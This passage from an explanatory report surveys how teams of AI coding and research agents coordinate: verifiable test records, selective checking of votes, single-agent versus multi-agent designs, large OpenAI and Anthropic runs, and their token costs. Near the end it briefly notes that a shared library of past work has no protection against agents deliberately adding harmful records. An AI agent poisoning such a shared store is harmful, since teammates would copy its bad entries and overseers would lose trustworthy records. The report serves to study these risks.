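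Tests with requirements that no agent could have known about don't explain the coordination gap in the earlier CooperBench results. A single agent faced the same tests, and its lead over two peers grows from 5.3 to 7.2 points when the unfair ones are excluded. Some failures that looked like poor coordination may still have come from those requirements.

Only one comparison, on 47 pairs, used the same model throughout (Claude Opus 4.6). Relic completed 28 pairs, a single agent 26 and two ordinary peers 13. Relic clearly improved on ordinary peers, but its two-pair lead over a single agent is too small to show that it does better. Relic also gave its peers reviews, tests and a common main version that both had to confirm, so the experiment doesn't show how much the learned rules added.

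### Claims that a teammate can check

Under Relic's interface rule, an agent has to attach evidence that the code works, instead of just reporting that it does, before a job counts as finished. Khatua and colleagues suggested a similar but simpler measure, that agents paste the relevant lines of code into their messages.

In the online shop from earlier, a harness could keep a record like this with the claim that refunds work:

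| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | A customer who returns one of three items gets a refund for one |
| Who checked | The verifier |
| How | An automated test that returns one item out of three |
| Version tested | The code as saved at 14:05 |
| Result | Passed |

If the coder changes the refund function at 14:20, the harness can mark the result as outdated without asking any agent. Because the record names a particular test, a successful test of full refunds can't turn into a general claim that "refunds work" as agents summarise each other's messages. The record doesn't guarantee that the test is good, since the test may contain the same mistake as the code, as in the bookshop example.

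Relic's rule similarly requires test results from the current version of the code. Du and colleagues measured the effect of enforcing all the rules together, so it is unknown how much this requirement contributed.

### Which results to check

Checking every claim takes time, so a team may want to check only the doubtful ones, such as those on which agents disagree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show when relying on disagreement to decide what to check is a mistake.

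In the model, nine agents decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each agent is normally wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. But in 10 percent of cases they all rely on the same bad evidence, such as an outdated document, and each is then wrong 80 or 90 percent of the time. A verifier can replace the majority's answer with its own, which is wrong 2 percent of the time.

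| Share of final answers that are wrong | Bad evidence misleads 80% of agents | Bad evidence misleads 90% of agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Check cases at random | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Check close votes | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Check where the expected benefit is greatest | 7.9% | 6.7% |

All three ways of checking cover about a quarter of the cases. When bad evidence misleads 80 percent of the agents, checking close votes works best. At 90 percent, it works worse than choosing cases at random, because the mistakes are then in the cases where all the agents agree.

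The probability that a case is ordinary and all nine agents get it right is 0.9 × 0.8⁹, or 12.1 percent. The probability that the evidence is bad and misleads all nine is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 3.9 percent. Other ways of reaching a unanimous vote are rare enough to ignore, so about 24 percent of unanimous answers are wrong (3.9 out of 16.0). If bad evidence misleads each agent with a probability of 80 percent instead of 90, the share of wrong answers falls to 10 percent.

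In general, the benefit of checking a vote with margin *m* is

Δ(*m*) = *e*(*m*) − *v*(*m*)

where *e*(*m*) is how often the majority is wrong at that margin and *v*(*m*) is how often the verifier is. A team with a limited number of checks should use them where Δ is largest.

The verifier must not depend on the same evidence. If bad evidence always misleads the verifier too, checking every case in the 80 percent version leaves 11.8 percent of answers wrong, slightly more than with no checks.

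Krishnamaneni and Kurni ran no language models and assumed the error rates, so a developer would have to estimate the real rates from tasks with known answers. Their model still shows why a team should record where each agent got its information. Without that record, the team cannot tell whether nine opinions are independent or all come from one document.

### One agent or several

The simplest way to prevent false beliefs about teammates is to use a single agent. Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued for this in June 2025 in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, which gives two principles, "Share context" and "Actions carry implicit decisions". If one agent draws the background of a game and another draws the main character, each has to choose a style and may not think to report it, so the two pictures may not match. A single agent would remember the style of the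 first picture when it drew the second. In a discussion that September, recorded in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan compared splitting up a task to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost from one agent to the next.

In June 2025, the same month as Yan's essay, Anthropic argued for using several agents. Its research system, in which Claude Opus 4 led Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on the company's own test. Anthropic warned that such systems use up tokens quickly, and some of the gain may simply come from the extra tokens.

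The two companies were mostly discussing different jobs. Two research agents that read the same page only waste effort, whereas the choices one coding agent makes as it writes code can break another's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025) tested several team structures on a range of tasks. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, adding agents on a fixed budget can make the results worse, particularly on long tasks, because agents spend effort on coordination, compete for tools and amplify errors.

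Both sides have since moved towards a similar position. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition now uses several agents, but only when a single agent does the writing and the others contribute intelligence to the task. He still sees little practical use of groups that write in parallel. OpenAI's developer guide, *Multi-agent*, recommends several agents for independent pieces of work and one agent when several would compete to change the same thing. These judgements come from experience rather than controlled comparisons, but they fit the CooperBench runs, in which peers did worse than one agent and a pair did better when one of them combined the code.

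According to gu-log's *multi-agent*, a collection of article summaries, one of Cognition's working arrangements is a reviewer that starts with a clean context and finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes. The clean context departs from Yan's first principle, probably for a good reason. An agent that continues someone's work needs to know what they decided and why, but a reviewer that has read the same reasoning may repeat its mistakes, as the auditors in Arslan's supply chain did.

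OpenAI's software also lets an agent request a list of the other agents, with each one's status and the last task it received. The list shows who is doing what, but an agent still has to ask a teammate what it has found out.

### Very large teams

In September 2026, OpenAI used a far larger team to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), the company divided the agents into groups and let them exchange messages within each group. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Codex, the company's coding tool, later collected the most useful findings from each group, and the researchers used them to write new instructions. The group that found the solution had received such instructions and had about 10,000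 agents working at once.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. They found the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

This design resembles the smaller ones. A central summary carried findings between groups, as in CoThinker, and a program checked the result rather than another agent. Mathematics suits this approach because a single correct proof is enough. If a thousand agents misunderstand each other, they waste their own effort but don't spoil a proof that others have found, whereas when agents write software together, one agent's wrong assumption can break everyone's work.

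It's unclear whether OpenAI succeeded because of the way its agents shared information. The company used a new model that was much more capable than its public ones, and it reports no run in which the same number of agents worked without messages or summaries. It also doesn't explain how an agent in a group of 10,000 found out what the others had already tried.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares a team of agents with agents that worked independently. The team's 45 agents coordinated through a shared forum as they searched 15 software projects for security flaws, and they found 266 using 27 million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, but they were restricted to the core of each project, while the team could look anywhere. Counting only flaws in the core, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient. Only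 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so using both methods was more productive than using only one.

The forum agents did not depend on each other's work. Coordination was harder when Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together. In teams of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 sets of changes and Claude Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were merged into the game. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged their changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

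Anthropic also noticed that agents can be too similar. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents each started a separate line of work and gave it the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Dividing up work requires members to do different things, and copies of one model that start with the same instructions tend to choose the same task, although psychologists would expect people who think so much alike to coordinate well. OpenAI avoided some of this duplication by giving its groups opposite versions of the problem.

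Better models may make some of these designs unnecessary. On Anthropic's own hidden-profile tasks, which offered two options, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the right one about 85 percent of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The Mythos 5 groups still did worse than a single agent with all the facts, which was right nearly every time.

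### What the designs cost

Most of these designs use more tokens than the arrangement they replace.

| Design | Compared with | Tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoThinker (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | One agent that answers once | About 20 times as many |
| LLMA-Mem, seven agents (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | LLMA-Mem, one agent | 6.4 times as many |
| Relic, eight agents | The same team without learned rules | 1.7 times as many |
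| Library of past work | The same agent without the library | 11 to 34% fewer per completed task |

The benefit of the extra tokens depends on the model and the task. The seven Claude agents scored 78.2 for work quality, compared with 77.1 for the single agent. With Qwen3-next-80B, the score rose from 61.0 to 75.7, although this experiment had only 16 tasks. CoThinker scored 75.3 on maths with Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 60.9 for one agent and 69.4 for agents that debated at about the same cost. On tasks that were mainly about following instructions, it did worse than a single agent with all three Gemini models. Those tasks were already simple, and the discussion added text to read without making them easier.

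The OpenAI run cost far more. Company executives put its cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Combining work also causes delay. In the CooperBench team, the lead typically worked for another 2 minutes and 12 seconds after the member had finished, which was about half of the total time. The lead was also a single point of failure. In 87 percent of the team's failures, the tests could not start, usually because the lead had submitted a program that did not run.

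A directory needs upkeep, but none of these experiments tested what happens when an entry becomes outdated. LLMA-Mem calculates an agent's overall reliability by dividing its successes by all the tasks it has done. Suppose an agent succeeds at 32 of its first 40 tasks, then loses access to a database and fails the next 10. Its rating falls only from 80 to 64 percent, so the system may keep assigning it work it can no longer do. Counting only recent tasks would correct this sooner, but the rating would then depend more on luck. Relic lets agents amend or retire a rule that no longer fits, but in 60 runs, 393 of the 405 rules that teams adopted were still in force at the end. Perhaps nearly all were good rules, but teams may also find it easier to add a rule than to drop one.

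A shared store can spread mistakes as well as knowledge. Wu and colleagues compared different versions of LLMA-Mem on programming tasks with Qwen3-32B. Teams scored 49.4 when each agent had a private memory, 48.6 when all agents shared one, 46.9 when they shared only part of their memory, and 48.0 with no memory. The differences are small and come from one model. Wu and colleagues plausibly suggest that an agent testing code may retrieve a lesson that a teammate learned while writing it, and that the lesson may not apply to testing.

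The library of past work has a similar weakness. It accepts only records of successful tasks, but an agent can succeed despite a mistaken step, and others may then copy the mistake. Kim, He and colleagues also note that the library has no protection against agents that deliberately add harmful records.

A wrong entry in a shared store can also produce the misleading unanimous votes in Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model. The store should keep the source of each entry so that a verifier can check the original document or rerun the test.
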